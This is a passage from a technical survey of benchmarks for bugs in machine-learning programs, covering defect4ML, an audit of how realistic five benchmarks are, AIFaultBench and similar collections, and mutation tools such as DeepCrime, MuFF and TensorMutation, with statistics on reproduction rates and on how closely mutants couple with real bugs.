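which is about 0.45σ when n is 10. If σ is one percentage point, a difference between single runs has to exceed about 2.8 points before it is significant at the usual 5% level. With averages of ten runs, 0.9 points is enough. A bug that costs half a point of accuracy would still often go unnoticed, and lowering the threshold to half a point would take about 31 runs of each version. That is cheap for a toy program. For a detector that takes two days to train, it would mean four months of computing on one machine.

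### Bug 84: a classifier that cannot learn

Bug 84 comes from a Stack Overflow question about a small Keras program meant to learn XOR, a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Training finishes without an error message, but the loss never changes and the accuracy stays near 66%.

The fault is in the last layer's activation function, the formula that turns the layer's raw numbers into outputs. The programmer used softmax, which converts d raw numbers z₁, …, z_d into d positive numbers:

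sᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_d)).

The outputs always add up to 1, as *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) proves, so they can serve as probabilities for d classes. But if the layer has only one unit, its single output has to be 1:

s = exp(z) / exp(z) = 1, whatever z is.

The constant loss points to a one-unit layer of this kind, because a two-unit softmax layer is able to learn XOR.

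Training cannot repair the mistake. It adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient for every weight in this network includes the derivative of softmax as a factor. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) gives that derivative as

∂sᵢ/∂zⱼ = sᵢ(δᵢⱼ − sⱼ),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are equal and 0 otherwise. For a single unit this is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. Every gradient is therefore zero, and the weights keep their random starting values however long the program runs.

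A network that always outputs 1 has an accuracy equal to the share of examples whose correct output is 1. That share is 50% in the four-row XOR table, so an accuracy of 66% suggests that the correct outputs in this program's data include about two 1s for every 0.

Morovati and colleagues explain that softmax is useful when there are more than two classes, and say that removing it solves the problem. The fix is right, but the explanation is a little too broad, because softmax also works for two classes if the layer has two units. A debugging tool that flagged softmax in every two-class program would raise many false alarms.

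Zhou (2016) made the same mistake in a larger network, which ended in one unit followed by softmax, and asked a Keras users' group about it in *keras softmax classification always get 1*. The program's loss function multiplies the correct answer by the logarithm of the output. Since the output is always 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, the loss would be practically zero however wrong the network was, and anyone watching the loss would think that training had gone perfectly.

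Bug 84 is a good test for a debugging tool because the cause is certain and the repair takes one line, but it does not represent dangerous faults well. A pedestrian detector with this bug would find a pedestrian in every image, and its developers would notice at once. Program faults that remain in a released product are more likely to reduce accuracy slightly or affect only some inputs, and such faults are the hardest to confirm with ten runs.

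### Does it meet the five criteria?

Morovati and colleagues' claim to meet all five criteria is strongest on reproducibility, since each entry comes with its data, exact package versions and instructions. This advantage is shrinking as the benchmark ages. They left out Python versions before 3.6 as obsolete, but even Python 3.9, the newest version when they searched GitHub, lost official support in October 2025. The old versions still run, but a tool written for current frameworks may not work with them. Outsiders have also had trouble reproducing bugs from ML benchmarks in general. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* reports that its attempts succeeded for only 54% of bugs.

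The argument for verifiability is weaker. Morovati and colleagues consider it "implicitly satisfied" because the bugs are real and each has a link to its origin. But a link shows only that somebody had a problem and believed a change had solved it. The developers' own tests could confirm the fix for only 10 of the 62 GitHub bugs (16%) and none of the Stack Overflow bugs. (The paper also prints 13.3%, which is 10 out of the earlier 75.) For the other 90 bugs, the evidence is a commit message or an accepted answer, plus tests the researchers wrote for the benchmark. Those tests can show that the symptom differs between the buggy and fixed versions, but they cannot rule out that the fix hides the symptom without removing the cause.

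Covering two frameworks, Keras and TensorFlow, and a range of bug types and software versions makes the benchmark fairer. It cannot be used to test tools for PyTorch, the main rival framework, although Morovati and colleagues planned to add PyTorch bugs. *AIFaultBench*, a later collection of 770 faults, extends to language-model infrastructure and agents. Even tools for Keras and TensorFlow cannot use many of the defect4ML entries. When Morovati and colleagues picked 20 at random to try out two debugging tools, only 12 suited at least one of them.

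The benchmark also overlaps with the development of those two tools, NeuraLint and DeepLocalize. Three of its four authors had helped to create NeuraLint, and an early tally of its sources lists 18 bugs from the set published with NeuraLint and 18 from the set published with DeepLocalize. A tool's developers may have adjusted it, knowingly or not, to handle the bugs in their own set, so a good score on those bugs is weak evidence of how it performs on new ones. Nothing suggests that anyone rigged the comparison, and reusing published bugs saves a great deal of work. But a comparison of these tools should leave out the bugs that either team had already used, and *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* recommends independent benchmarks for this reason.

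The benchmark has a website where people can filter the bugs, submit new ones and ask for the removal of bad ones. It suits tools that detect or locate bugs better than tools that repair them. Unlike Defects4J, defect4ML includes unrelated edits in its fixes, and Morovati and colleagues tell anyone testing a repair tool to remove those edits first.

The website lets users filter bugs by the property each one violates, such as correctness, robustness, efficiency or fairness, but Morovati and colleagues state that all 100 bugs violate correctness. Elsewhere they describe classing one commit as an efficiency problem, so the labels may not be entirely consistent. The collection has no bugs under robustness, which they define as a system's ability to handle disturbances such as small changes to its input.

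### Relevance to safety-critical systems

Morovati and colleagues meet the relevance criterion by including only ML bugs. This makes defect4ML relevant to people who debug ML programs, but its relevance to safety is much harder to establish.

Morovati and colleagues do not identify any entry as coming from a safety-critical system, although four companies with aerospace businesses (Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier) were partners in a project that helped to fund the work. They did not select entries by a program's purpose or the consequences of its failure. The labels do not record these either, so a user cannot pick out code for driving or medicine, if the collection contains any. A public Keras project that classifies chest X-rays could easily have passed the filters, but it would more likely be a student's exercise than software from a hospital.

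The defect4ML benchmark includes only mistakes in ML program code, so it also leaves out much of what goes wrong in such systems. It contains no data faults, although 95% of the developers in Humbatova and colleagues' survey had met problems with training data. Bugs in the frameworks themselves are missing too, although a single mistake there can affect every model built with them. The rule against causes outside ML excludes most faults in route planning, configuration and the flow of data between modules, which account for a large part of the recorded repairs in Apollo and Autoware.

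## Audits of real-bug benchmarks and the AIFaultBench collection

Even the faults that a real-bug benchmark includes may differ from the ones developers reported. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (first posted in December 2024, revised in October 2026), Jahangirova, Humbatova, Kim, Yoo and Tonella checked five benchmarks against the original posts and code changes. In the revised version, 305 of the 490 bugs were eligible for study, and 47 of those (15.4%) met all four of the auditors' conditions for realism. The auditors tried to run 90 bugs and reproduced 49 (54%). The first version gave 18.5% and 52%, and those figures still appear in papers that cite it.

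The five benchmarks were defect4ML; TFBugs2018, which holds the TensorFlow bugs from Zhang and colleagues' survey; the 40 bugs published with the debugging tool DeepLocalize; 58 bugs published with a similar tool, DeepFD; and SFData, a set of tensor-shape faults, in which a program handles an array of the wrong shape. The auditors point out that the creators of four of the five sets built them to evaluate their own methods.

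### Four conditions for a real bug

Two of the auditors divided the bugs between them and compared the benchmark's files with the source, ignoring harmless differences such as extra print statements. They found violations of every condition in the first version, which had 314 eligible bugs.

- The buggy program must match its source. In 11 of the DeepFD bugs, the benchmark's authors had removed 20% of the training data from the buggy version.
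- The fix must match one proposed in the source. For six DeepLocalize bugs, the benchmark's fix appeared in none of the answers or code changes.
- The training data must be the data the developer used. Many Stack Overflow posts do not identify their data, so whoever builds the benchmark has to choose some.
- The training data must be real, meaning an existing dataset or meaningful generated data, such as points calculated from a formula. The smallest made-up dataset in defect4ML had five inputs.

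The first two conditions keep the answer key accurate. When the DeepLocalize benchmark was built, the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, was cut in seven of its bugs. Too few epochs alone can lower accuracy, so these programs may contain a second fault that their developers never made. A tool that correctly reported this fault would be marked wrong, because the answer key is based on the original post.

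The auditors were lenient in some respects. If a post showed only part of a program, they accepted any code the benchmark supplied for the rest. A fix could use only some of the suggestions in an answer. If the answer recommended changing a setting without giving a value, they accepted any new value.

The data conditions excluded the most bugs. In the first version, the buggy code matched its source in 81% of cases and the fix matched in 78%, but fewer than half of the bugs used the original training data and only about a third used real data.

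### Running the bugs

A shape fault can crash a program regardless of the values in the array. For example, a layer that expects a row of 784 values crashes on a 28-by-28 grid whether the grid holds random numbers or a photograph. People who report such faults also often post placeholder data. The auditors therefore waived the two data conditions for SFData, which raised the number of bugs they tried to run from 47 to 90.

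The buggy and fixed versions each ran 20 times. For a crash, the buggy version had to fail and the fixed version had to run. For poor performance, the fix had to improve performance by a statistically significant and more than negligible amount. A bug counted as stable if the fix helped in all 20 runs.

| Benchmark | Bugs tried | Blocked by old software versions | Reproduced | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
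| TFBugs2018 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
| DeepLocalize | 11 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepFD | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| defect4ML | 29 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| SFData | 44 | 11 | 29 | 29 |
| Total | 90 | 19 | 49 | 46 |

The shape faults in SFData raise the overall rate. Without them, the auditors reproduced 20 of 46 bugs, or 43%. Age also explains some of the failures. For every set except defect4ML, the auditors used recent versions of Python and TensorFlow because the older versions were unrecorded or impossible to install. They argue that a benchmark for new tools should run on current software. They also recommend packaging each bug in a container, a sealed copy of the software it needs.

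A performance bug may be real even if an attempt to reproduce it fails. As with defect4ML's ten-run averages, small effects are easy to miss. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, a fix worth half a point will usually fail the test even with 20 runs of each version. The stability requirement is much stricter. If each run pairs one buggy model with one fixed model, a fix must be worth about 2.6 standard deviations to have even a 50% chance of helping in all 20 pairs. A benchmark restricted to stable bugs would be convenient to use, but it would leave out most faults that lower a pedestrian detector's accuracy by half a point.

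### What happened to defect4ML

Of defect4ML's 100 entries, 68 were eligible, 29 met all four conditions and 12 could be reproduced.

The first version of the audit excluded 30 entries as ineligible, and the revised version excluded 32. Of the original 30, seven contained no bug, because the buggy and fixed programs were identical or differed only in variable names and print statements. Three duplicated other entries, two had no stated source, and one had files unrelated to its source. The remaining 17 were "how to" questions or problems outside deep learning, such as ordinary programming errors. Whether ordinary programming errors belong in the collection depends on how one defines an ML bug, but an entry whose buggy and fixed programs are identical is useless for testing a debugging tool.

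According to the first version, 49 of the 70 eligible entries had faithful buggy and fixed code, and 27 of those also had the original, real data. In six entries, Morovati and colleagues had changed settings such as the number of epochs or the loss function. Two buggy programs already contained part of the fix, and one entry had its buggy and fixed files swapped.

In the revised audit, outdated software blocked two of the 29 realistic bugs, and another 15 failed for other reasons. The first version, which reproduced 12 of 27, lists nine bugs whose fix improved accuracy by too little to be significant, five whose programs stopped with errors, and two whose fixed version did worse than the buggy one. (These add up to 16, one more than the number that failed.)

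These results weaken Morovati and colleagues' argument that a link to the source makes a bug verifiable, since the auditors followed the links and often found something different. Even so, defect4ML was the most realistic of the five benchmarks. It supplied 29 of the 47 bugs that met every condition, from 68 eligible entries, while the other four together supplied 18 from 237. All 12 of its reproduced bugs were stable. The auditors did not try to run the entries that failed their conditions, so more than 12 of defect4ML's 100 bugs may well be reproducible.

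### Mostly digits and Keras

The benchmarks are more like one another than like software in use. According to the first version's counts, 71% of the bugs were in Keras programs, and 80% of those with an identifiable task involved classification, where a model assigns each input to a category. Of 90 bugs with real training data, 48 used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits that many people use to learn ML, and another ten used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

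The faults also repeat. The auditors broke the bugs into 592 changes, and wrong activation functions, wrong data preparation and wrong numbers of epochs made up 44% of them. Benchmark authors may have introduced some of the epoch faults themselves. A tool that handled only these three fault types would score well. Of the 52 fault types present, 22 appeared just once, so even a perfect result on one of those would be little evidence of how well a tool handles that type. The revised audit also found that 38% of the bugs combined several faults, so it is unclear how to score a tool that finds only one of them.

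About 84% of the bugs came from Stack Overflow. Developers often publish an ML project on GitHub only after the model works, so the mistakes they made along the way never appear there. The auditors suggest observing developers at work and recording their mistakes, but acknowledge that this would be very expensive.

### Are the conditions too strict?

The requirement for real data is the easiest to dispute, because someone who tries out a network on random numbers and asks why it crashes has a real bug. In the first version, 147 bugs used the same training data as their source but only 109 used real data, so at least 38 entries copied data that the auditors considered fake. Rejecting those entries confuses whether a bug happened with whether it resembles the bugs in serious projects. The rule does allow some toy data, since the auditors counted the XOR table in defect4ML's bug 84 as real.

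Whether a bug report needs real data depends on the symptom. A report of low accuracy does, because if the labels are random, no fix can raise a model's accuracy on new examples above chance. A call to a function that the framework has removed fails on any data. The auditors accepted this reasoning for the shape faults in SFData, but still applied the data conditions to crashes in the other four sets. Deciding bug by bug would have been more consistent. Exempting only SFData raises the share of acceptable bugs from 15.4% to 29.5%.

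The auditors have themselves used bugs that fail the audit's conditions. The same five researchers compared debugging tools in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), and kept nine of the 58 DeepFD faults as real for that comparison. The revised audit presents two of those nine as examples of violations.

For *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) selected differently from the same material because they wanted faulty models that run to the end and can be compared with correct ones. They required a classification task, test data and code that works in Python 3.8, but did not check each program against its source. They kept 24 of defect4ML's 100 bugs, 18 of DeepLocalize's 40 and 25 of DeepFD's 58, and dropped SFData entirely because a program that stops at a shape error produces no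 model to study. The two teams roughly agree on how much of defect4ML is usable but disagree widely on DeepFD, where the auditors accepted only two bugs. Many DeepFD programs evidently run well enough but differ from what their developers wrote.

The conditions on code and fixes are reasonable for a benchmark that calls its bugs real. In the first version, about half of the bugs outside SFData met both. The 15.4% figure is therefore best read as the share that meets a demanding definition. A definition that required real data only where the symptom depends on it would give a figure between 15.4% and one half.

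### AIFaultBench

Shah, Rahman and Khomh released *AIFaultBench* in October 2026 and cited the audit's first version as one of their reasons. The collection has 770 bugs reported between July 2016 and July 2026, from 105 projects run by 76 organisations. It took about 1,640 person-hours to build, or just over two hours per bug.

The selection started with GitHub projects whose topic tags concerned AI. Keeping only those with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks) and some activity since January 2023 left 5,365. Requiring at least ten watchers and ten closed reports reduced this to 3,289 projects, with 977,172 closed reports in total. From these, 1,000 were sampled across six classes of system.

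Next, the researchers scored each report for completeness. A report gained a point for each of four items it contained and lost a point for each one missing: a description of the failure, steps or code to reproduce it, diagnostic evidence such as an error message, and information about the required data and software. They kept only reports with a positive total, which required at least three of the four items. They also removed support questions and feature requests, and took the developers' code changes as evidence that somebody had investigated the problem.

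They then spent up to three hours trying to reproduce each bug by hand. They fixed the random seeds, the starting values that determine a program's random choices, and ran each script three times. A bug counted as reproduced only if all three runs matched the report. For a crash, the error message had to be identical, and for a silent fault, the numerical result had to be within 5% of the faulty value in the report. They reproduced 652 bugs, or 84.7%. The *AIFaultBench* dataset page lists the rate for each class.

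| Class of system | Bugs | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 307 | 83% |
| Language-model infrastructure | 151 | 75% |
| Agents | 130 | 92% |
| Other machine learning | 118 | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 40 | 92% |
| AI tooling | 24 | 100% |

Of the 118 failures, 46 needed something the researchers could not get, such as particular hardware, data or login credentials. The other 72 did not show the reported behaviour on the recorded version, or were affected by changes in other software or by randomness. Keeping these failures in the collection, with the reasons for them, is more useful than deleting them, because readers can see which kinds of bugs the 652 under-represent.

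The three-out-of-three rule establishes less than the audit's 20 runs. If runs are independent, a bug that appears with probability p in each run passes with probability p³, so one that appears 80% of the time passes about half the time. With fixed seeds, the runs are far from independent, so three matching results show that other people can repeat the same computation, which is what a benchmark needs, but not that the bug would appear with other seeds.

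The 5% tolerance can also let a correct program pass as buggy. If a user reports that a model is stuck at 60% accuracy and the tolerance is relative, any result from 57% to 63% counts as a reproduction, including a correct program's score of 62%. The auditors avoided this problem by comparing the buggy program with the fixed one, whereas *AIFaultBench* compares it only with the report. The reproduction rates of 85% and 54% therefore measure different things, even setting aside that Shah, Rahman and Khomh had already removed incomplete reports.

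### AIFaultBench against the four conditions

AIFaultBench is strongest on the first condition. Each entry has a script that downloads the project's own code at the recorded version, so the faulty program is the developers' work, a clear advantage over entries rebuilt from Stack Overflow fragments. However, the researchers wrote the short script that triggers the bug.

The second condition is only partly met. The records link to the developers' fixes where available, but the reproduction test did not run the fixed version. Shah, Rahman and Khomh warn that their evidence does not guarantee that a repair is correct, and tell anyone evaluating repair tools to add the project's own tests.

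The collection did not require entries to include original, real training data. This hardly matters for many of the bugs. *RepGen* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) gives an example from a public library of language-model code. The program was supposed to replace the placeholder value −100 in its input before passing the input to a neural network. It made a cleaned copy but passed the original, without any error message. A script can show this fault by running the program on two short rows of made-up numbers and checking what the network receives. But showing a fault that lowers a trained model's accuracy usually requires the original data, and only an outside audit could establish how many such entries would pass.

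RepGen uses a language model to write and check such scripts. It reproduced 85 of 106 bugs (80%) from 16 projects, compared with 60% for the best of 24 simpler uses of language models. That could make large benchmarks much less work to build. However, the language model also judges whether the result matches the report, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it can misread the output, particularly for silent bugs. They also cite an earlier study in which the success rate for reproduction by hand was about 3%. AIFaultBench's rate, also by hand, was 85%. The difference probably reflects which reports people chose to attempt more than how reproducible ML bugs are.

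The collection covers far more kinds of system than defect4ML, but its filters favour active, popular Python projects. Shah, Rahman and Khomh say that smaller, private and non-Python systems may be poorly represented, and that the proportions in the collection do not measure how common faults are. As with defect4ML, the labels do not help a user pick out bugs in safety-critical software, because the six classes sort systems by technique.

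### Narrower collections

Some recent sets trade breadth for stronger evidence about each bug. *JunoBench* (Wang, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026) contains 111 crashes from notebooks on Kaggle, a site for sharing data and ML code. A notebook is a program divided into cells that the user can run in any order, and 20 of the crashes came from running cells in the wrong order. Each reproduction had to crash in the same cell with the same error as the original. All the bugs run in one archived container, as the auditors had recommended, and a single command confirms that every buggy notebook crashes and every fixed one finishes.

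JunoBench would nevertheless do badly in the audit. Wang and colleagues wrote the fixes themselves, shrank large datasets (one from 2.5 GB to 94 MB), and replaced four restricted datasets with random values. The set can still test whether a tool can explain a crash, and they checked that the smaller datasets produced the same crashes as the originals. But because they wrote the fixes, a repair tool is compared with their idea of a good fix. The set contains no silent faults. It also can't be used to estimate how often each kind of crash occurs, because Wang and colleagues balanced it across software libraries.

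Their work also gives a rare check on labels assigned without running the code. In an earlier survey, some of the same researchers had labelled the causes of 74 of these crashes from the notebooks alone. After reproducing and fixing the crashes, the team changed seven of those labels (9.5%). The bug surveys that people use to choose faultloads may have a similar error rate, and probably a higher one for silent faults, which leave no error message.

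Silent faults have their own small sets. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool for checking training spread over many processors and tests it on 11 silent bugs recreated from the old code of two Nvidia libraries. The tool found all 11, and then three new ones that Nvidia confirmed. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) instead records how models with known faults behave from epoch to epoch, for researchers who want to diagnose a fault from the course of training.

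Testing a tool on even a small set of real bugs can reveal limits that artificial bugs don't. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a tool that checks a PyTorch model before training, using a single batch of data. On 191 models of types that were new to the tool, it detected 78% of the bugs Gwardys had inserted. He then examined two collections of real silent bugs and found that only 3 of 28 in one and 3 of 18 in the other were of a kind that any such check could detect. The tool caught all of those he could adapt for it.

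## Artificial faults made by mutation

Reproducible real bugs are scarce and take a lot of work to collect. The audit ended with 49, and each entry in AIFaultBench took about two hours. In contrast, researchers can make as many artificial faults as they like, usually by mutation, and know exactly where each one is. A mutation operator is a rule for changing a program slightly, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and each changed copy is called a mutant.

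A test kills a mutant if the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it. Testers can try to kill as many mutants as possible, because a test set that kills few of them probably has gaps. Researchers can also use mutants in place of real faults to compare debugging tools, and then the set of mutants is a faultload. This second use depends on mutants behaving like real faults.

### The coupling hypothesis

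DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward justified mutation in 1978 by assuming that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small changes resemble real mistakes. They also proposed the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests able to catch every simple fault will also catch more complex ones.

Just and colleagues tested the coupling effect in 2014 on the 357 real Java bugs in Defects4J. According to *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023), they searched for a mutant for each bug that passes every test that misses the bug but fails the test that reveals it. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reports that 262 of the bugs (73%) had such a mutant, 32 would have needed stronger or new mutation operators, and 63 had no link to mutants. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) later confirmed the coupling effect in production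 software at Google.

For years, ML had no comparable evidence. *DeepMutation* (2018), one of the first attempts to mutate neural networks, left the comparison of mutations with human mistakes to future work.

### Changing the program or changing the weights

A pre-training mutant comes from changing the training code or data and then training a new model. DeepCrime, which Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella released in 2021, makes mutants this way. *DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepCrime's developers derived 35 operators from Humbatova's taxonomy and the surveys by Zhang, Islam and their colleagues, and implemented 24 of them. One operator mislabels a share of the training examples. Another replaces a layer's activation function, which is roughly the mistake in defect4ML's bug 84.

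A post-training mutant is a trained model that has been altered. DeepMutation++ (2019) has one operator that multiplies some weights by random noise and another that flips the sign of a neuron's output. *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) added two gentler operators. Weight Inhibitor picks 5% of the weights at random and multiplies each by 1 − λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Neuron Inhibitor multiplies the outgoing weights of randomly selected neurons by the same factor. The closest real equivalents to post-training mutants are the bit flips that hardware faults cause in running models. Developers do not edit weights by hand, so these mutants can resemble developers' bugs only in their effects.

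Post-training mutants are far cheaper, because nobody has to train them. Kim and colleagues timed the three tools on four models.

| Model | DeepMutation++ | MuFF | DeepCrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 13 s | 204 s | 1,212 s |
| Speaker recognition | 19 s | 255 s | 18,549 s |
| Direction of gaze | 14 s | 170 s | 22,445 s |
| Steering in a driving simulator | 44 s | 726 s | 39,976 s |
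| Average time per mutant | 23 s | 339 s | 20,545 s |

On average, MuFF was about 61 times faster than DeepCrime, but the ratio ranged from 6 for the digit model to 132 for the gaze-direction model. A single DeepCrime mutant of the steering model took 11 hours.

### Killing a model that varies from run to run

In ordinary software, one failed test is enough to kill a mutant. But two models trained with the same code misclassify somewhat different images, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that the mutation had an effect. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and the mutated program 20 times each and compares the two sets of accuracies. The test set kills the mutant if the difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05) and not negligible in size.

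MuFF applies the same test to mutants of 20 trained copies of the original. Earlier post-training tools relied on a single copy, which is risky. When Kim and colleagues applied DeepMutation++'s sign-flipping operator twice to the same digit classifier, the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points.

Many operators have a setting, such as the share of the training data to remove. DeepCrime searches for the mildest setting that the test set can still detect. It first removes 99% of the data, and if the test set kills that mutant, it tries 49.5%, and so on by repeated halving. The mutation score then compares the test set with the training data, which should reveal damage to the model most easily. In an example from Riccio and colleagues, the training data kill every mutant that lost at least 10% of its examples, while the test set kills only those that lost at least 25%. The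 mutation score for this operator is

(99 − 25) / (99 − 10) = 0.83.

The overall score is the average over all operators, with equal weight for each regardless of how often developers make the corresponding mistake. It therefore has the same weighting problem as the DBench-OLTP faultload.

Riccio and colleagues built DeepMetis to generate new test inputs that kill surviving mutants. The new inputs increased the test sets' ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. When the researchers held one mutant back during the search, the enlarged test set killed it 82% of the time. But the held-back mutants also came from DeepCrime, so the experiment does not show that the new inputs would find real bugs.

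Kim and colleagues judged mutants by how far the mutation score falls when a weak test set, made up of inputs the model finds easy, replaces a good one. The average fall over the four models was 77% for MuFF, 52% for DeepCrime and 17% for DeepMutation++. By this measure MuFF's mutants are the best goals for testers, though the measure involves no real bugs either. (In their study of realism, Ahmed and colleagues describe MuFF as slightly behind DeepCrime on this measure, which does not match these figures.)

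### Comparing mutants with 86 real bugs

In December 2025, Ahmed and colleagues made the first direct comparison of ML mutants with real bugs, and they later revised it. They used the 67 program faults they had selected from defect4ML, DeepLocalize and DeepFD, and 19 data faults, such as missing values and duplicates, from the CleanML collection.

For each bug, the researchers trained the buggy program and the fixed program five times each, then made mutants of the fixed one. DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per bug, each trained five times. DeepMutation++ altered the five trained copies of the fixed program, producing a median of 30 mutants per bug with its default settings and 16 in a second series with settings from mild to extreme. The researchers left out MuFF because it had only two operators and had not yet been peer reviewed.

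A test input kills a copy of a model if the matching copy of the fixed model classifies the input correctly and this copy does not. The killing probability KP(t) is the share of the five copies that input t kills. Ahmed and colleagues calculate it for the mutant (M) and for the real bug (F), and combine the two in two ways, summing over all test inputs:

coupling strength = Σ min(KP_M, KP_F) / Σ KP_M

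intersection over union = Σ min(KP_M, KP_F) / Σ max(KP_M, KP_F).

Coupling strength is the share of the mutant's failures that the real bug also causes. Intersection over union, or overlap for short, is also lower when the real bug causes failures that the mutant does not. Here is an invented example with five test inputs.

| Test input | KP, mutant | KP, real bug | Smaller of the two | Larger of the two |
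|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The coupling strength is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6, and the overlap is 0.6/3.0 = 0.2. Most of the mutant's failures are also failures of the real bug, but the mutant never fails on input 4, which the buggy program gets wrong every time. Even if the bug had shared all of the mutant's failures, the overlap could not have exceeded 1.0/2.6, or 0.38, because the mutant fails much less often than the bug.

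### How realistic the mutants were

Pre-training mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 bugs (65%) and the highest median overlap for 64 (74%). Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in favour of pre-training mutants, which probably affected the results for some of the seven bugs where both measures were close to zero. For one of these, the buggy and fixed models both had perfect accuracy, so no test input could distinguish them. Subtracting all seven from both counts would still leave 49 and 57. DeepCrime was clearly ahead of both series of DeepMutation++ mutants in the statistical tests, which do not depend on the rule for ties.

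The absolute levels matter more for a faultload, and they are modest. Most of DeepCrime's operators had a median coupling strength above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for the best operator in DeepMutation++. Median overlap ranged from about 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime's operators and stayed below 0.2 for those of DeepMutation++. The invented mutant above is therefore fairly typical. Some mutants of program faults came close to a perfect match, but overlap stayed below 0.4 for the data faults.

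When the failures of a mutant and a real bug overlap by 0.15 to 0.25, at least three-quarters of their combined failures occur with only one of the two. A tool that does well on such mutants may be responding to symptoms that the real bug does not cause. This matters less for testers who aim to kill mutants, because about half of the tests that kill a typical pre-training mutant also expose the real bug.

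Even the coupling figures are somewhat inflated, because the measure favours mild mutants. A mutant that fails on a single borderline image scores a perfect 1 if the real bug makes the model fail on that image at least as often. One of the operators with the highest coupling removes the validation set, the data that developers hold back to check progress during training. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, found that this operator left the trained weights unchanged in 13 of the 17 programs where it applied, so it is hard to see what real fault those mutants could represent.

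Differences in severity explain part of the low overlap. In the *TensorMutation* experiments, four of five bugs from defect4ML had roughly 4 to 120 times the total killing probability of DeepCrime's mutants. DeepCrime looks for mutants that are hard to kill, whereas people tend to report bugs with obvious effects. Such a gap would also distort estimates from fault seeding. A program fault that survives into a released product is probably milder than most benchmark bugs, so mutants may resemble it more closely than they resemble those bugs. Checking this would require a collection of such faults.

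Measuring a mutant's realism requires the real bug it was supposed to replace, so a benchmark builder without that bug cannot pick out the most realistic mutants. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, looked for kinds of mutation that tend to work well on any program. Using three collections of bugs, they kept the kinds of mutation for which at least a quarter of the mutants were above the median in both overlap and resistance to killing. They then tested the selection on held-out bugs from defect4ML.

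The number of mutants fell by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194. The share above the median on both counts rose only from 22% to 27%, and the medians barely changed. The selection therefore saves a lot of computing without making the typical mutant much more realistic. The saving is useful because DeepCrime can be slow. In an earlier experiment that Ahmed and Makedonski cite, it needed more than 123 hours for one small digit classifier. They also found that resistance and realism are largely unrelated, so choosing the mutants that are hardest to kill does not produce a realistic faultload.

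### Which real bugs mutation can imitate

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* lists the code changes that separate each buggy program from its fixed version, and checks whether any of DeepCrime's 24 mutation operators could make them. The operators could reproduce 218 of the 547 changes (40%), and every change in 62 of the 305 bugs (20%).

Two of the five benchmarks account for much of the shortfall. DeepCrime could reproduce only one of the 142 tensor-shape bugs in SFData because it has no operators for such faults. Leaving them out is sensible in a tool for judging test sets, since these faults leave no model to test. DeepCrime could reproduce none of the 21 TensorFlow bugs from TFBugs2018 because it works only with Keras. Without these two sets, the share it could reproduce rises to 61 of 142 bugs, or 43%.

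DeepCrime also makes only one change at a time, while 38% of the benchmark bugs combine several. The auditors counted a combined bug as reproducible if an operator exists for each of its parts, which assumes that somebody applies the tool repeatedly. Applied once, DeepCrime would reproduce fewer than 62 bugs. The auditors suggest adding the most common combinations, because trying all of them would be impractical.

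The share was highest for DeepFD, at 53%, compared with 34% for defect4ML. Some of DeepFD's matches may be circular. Its creators had removed 20% of the training data from some of the buggy programs, and one of DeepCrime's operators also removes training data, so DeepCrime may be reproducing faults that were already artificial.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 73% for Java, because Just and colleagues asked whether a mutant and a bug respond to the same tests, while the auditors asked whether a tool could make the same kind of edit. The same edit can also have very different effects. For example, replacing an activation function may ruin one network and hardly affect another.

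### TensorMutation

In November 2026, Ahmed and colleagues released TensorMutation to create mutants as realistic as pre-training mutants without training each one. It predicts how a DeepCrime mutation would have changed a model's weights and applies that change to the trained model.

The predictor is a neural network that works on graphs. It treats each neuron of the model as a point and each connection as a line with a weight. Given this graph and a request such as "halve the learning rate", it outputs a change for every weight. If the request is to change an activation function, the tool replaces the function directly and predicts only the weight changes.

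The predictor learned from 25,252 pairs of original and mutated models, which Ahmed and colleagues made from 71 small classifiers with 11 of DeepCrime's operators. They trained both models in a pair from the same random seed because otherwise the same neuron might end up in a different position in each model, and the difference between the weights would be meaningless. The predictor's training objective rewarded matching the mutant's outputs and changing the weights in the right direction.

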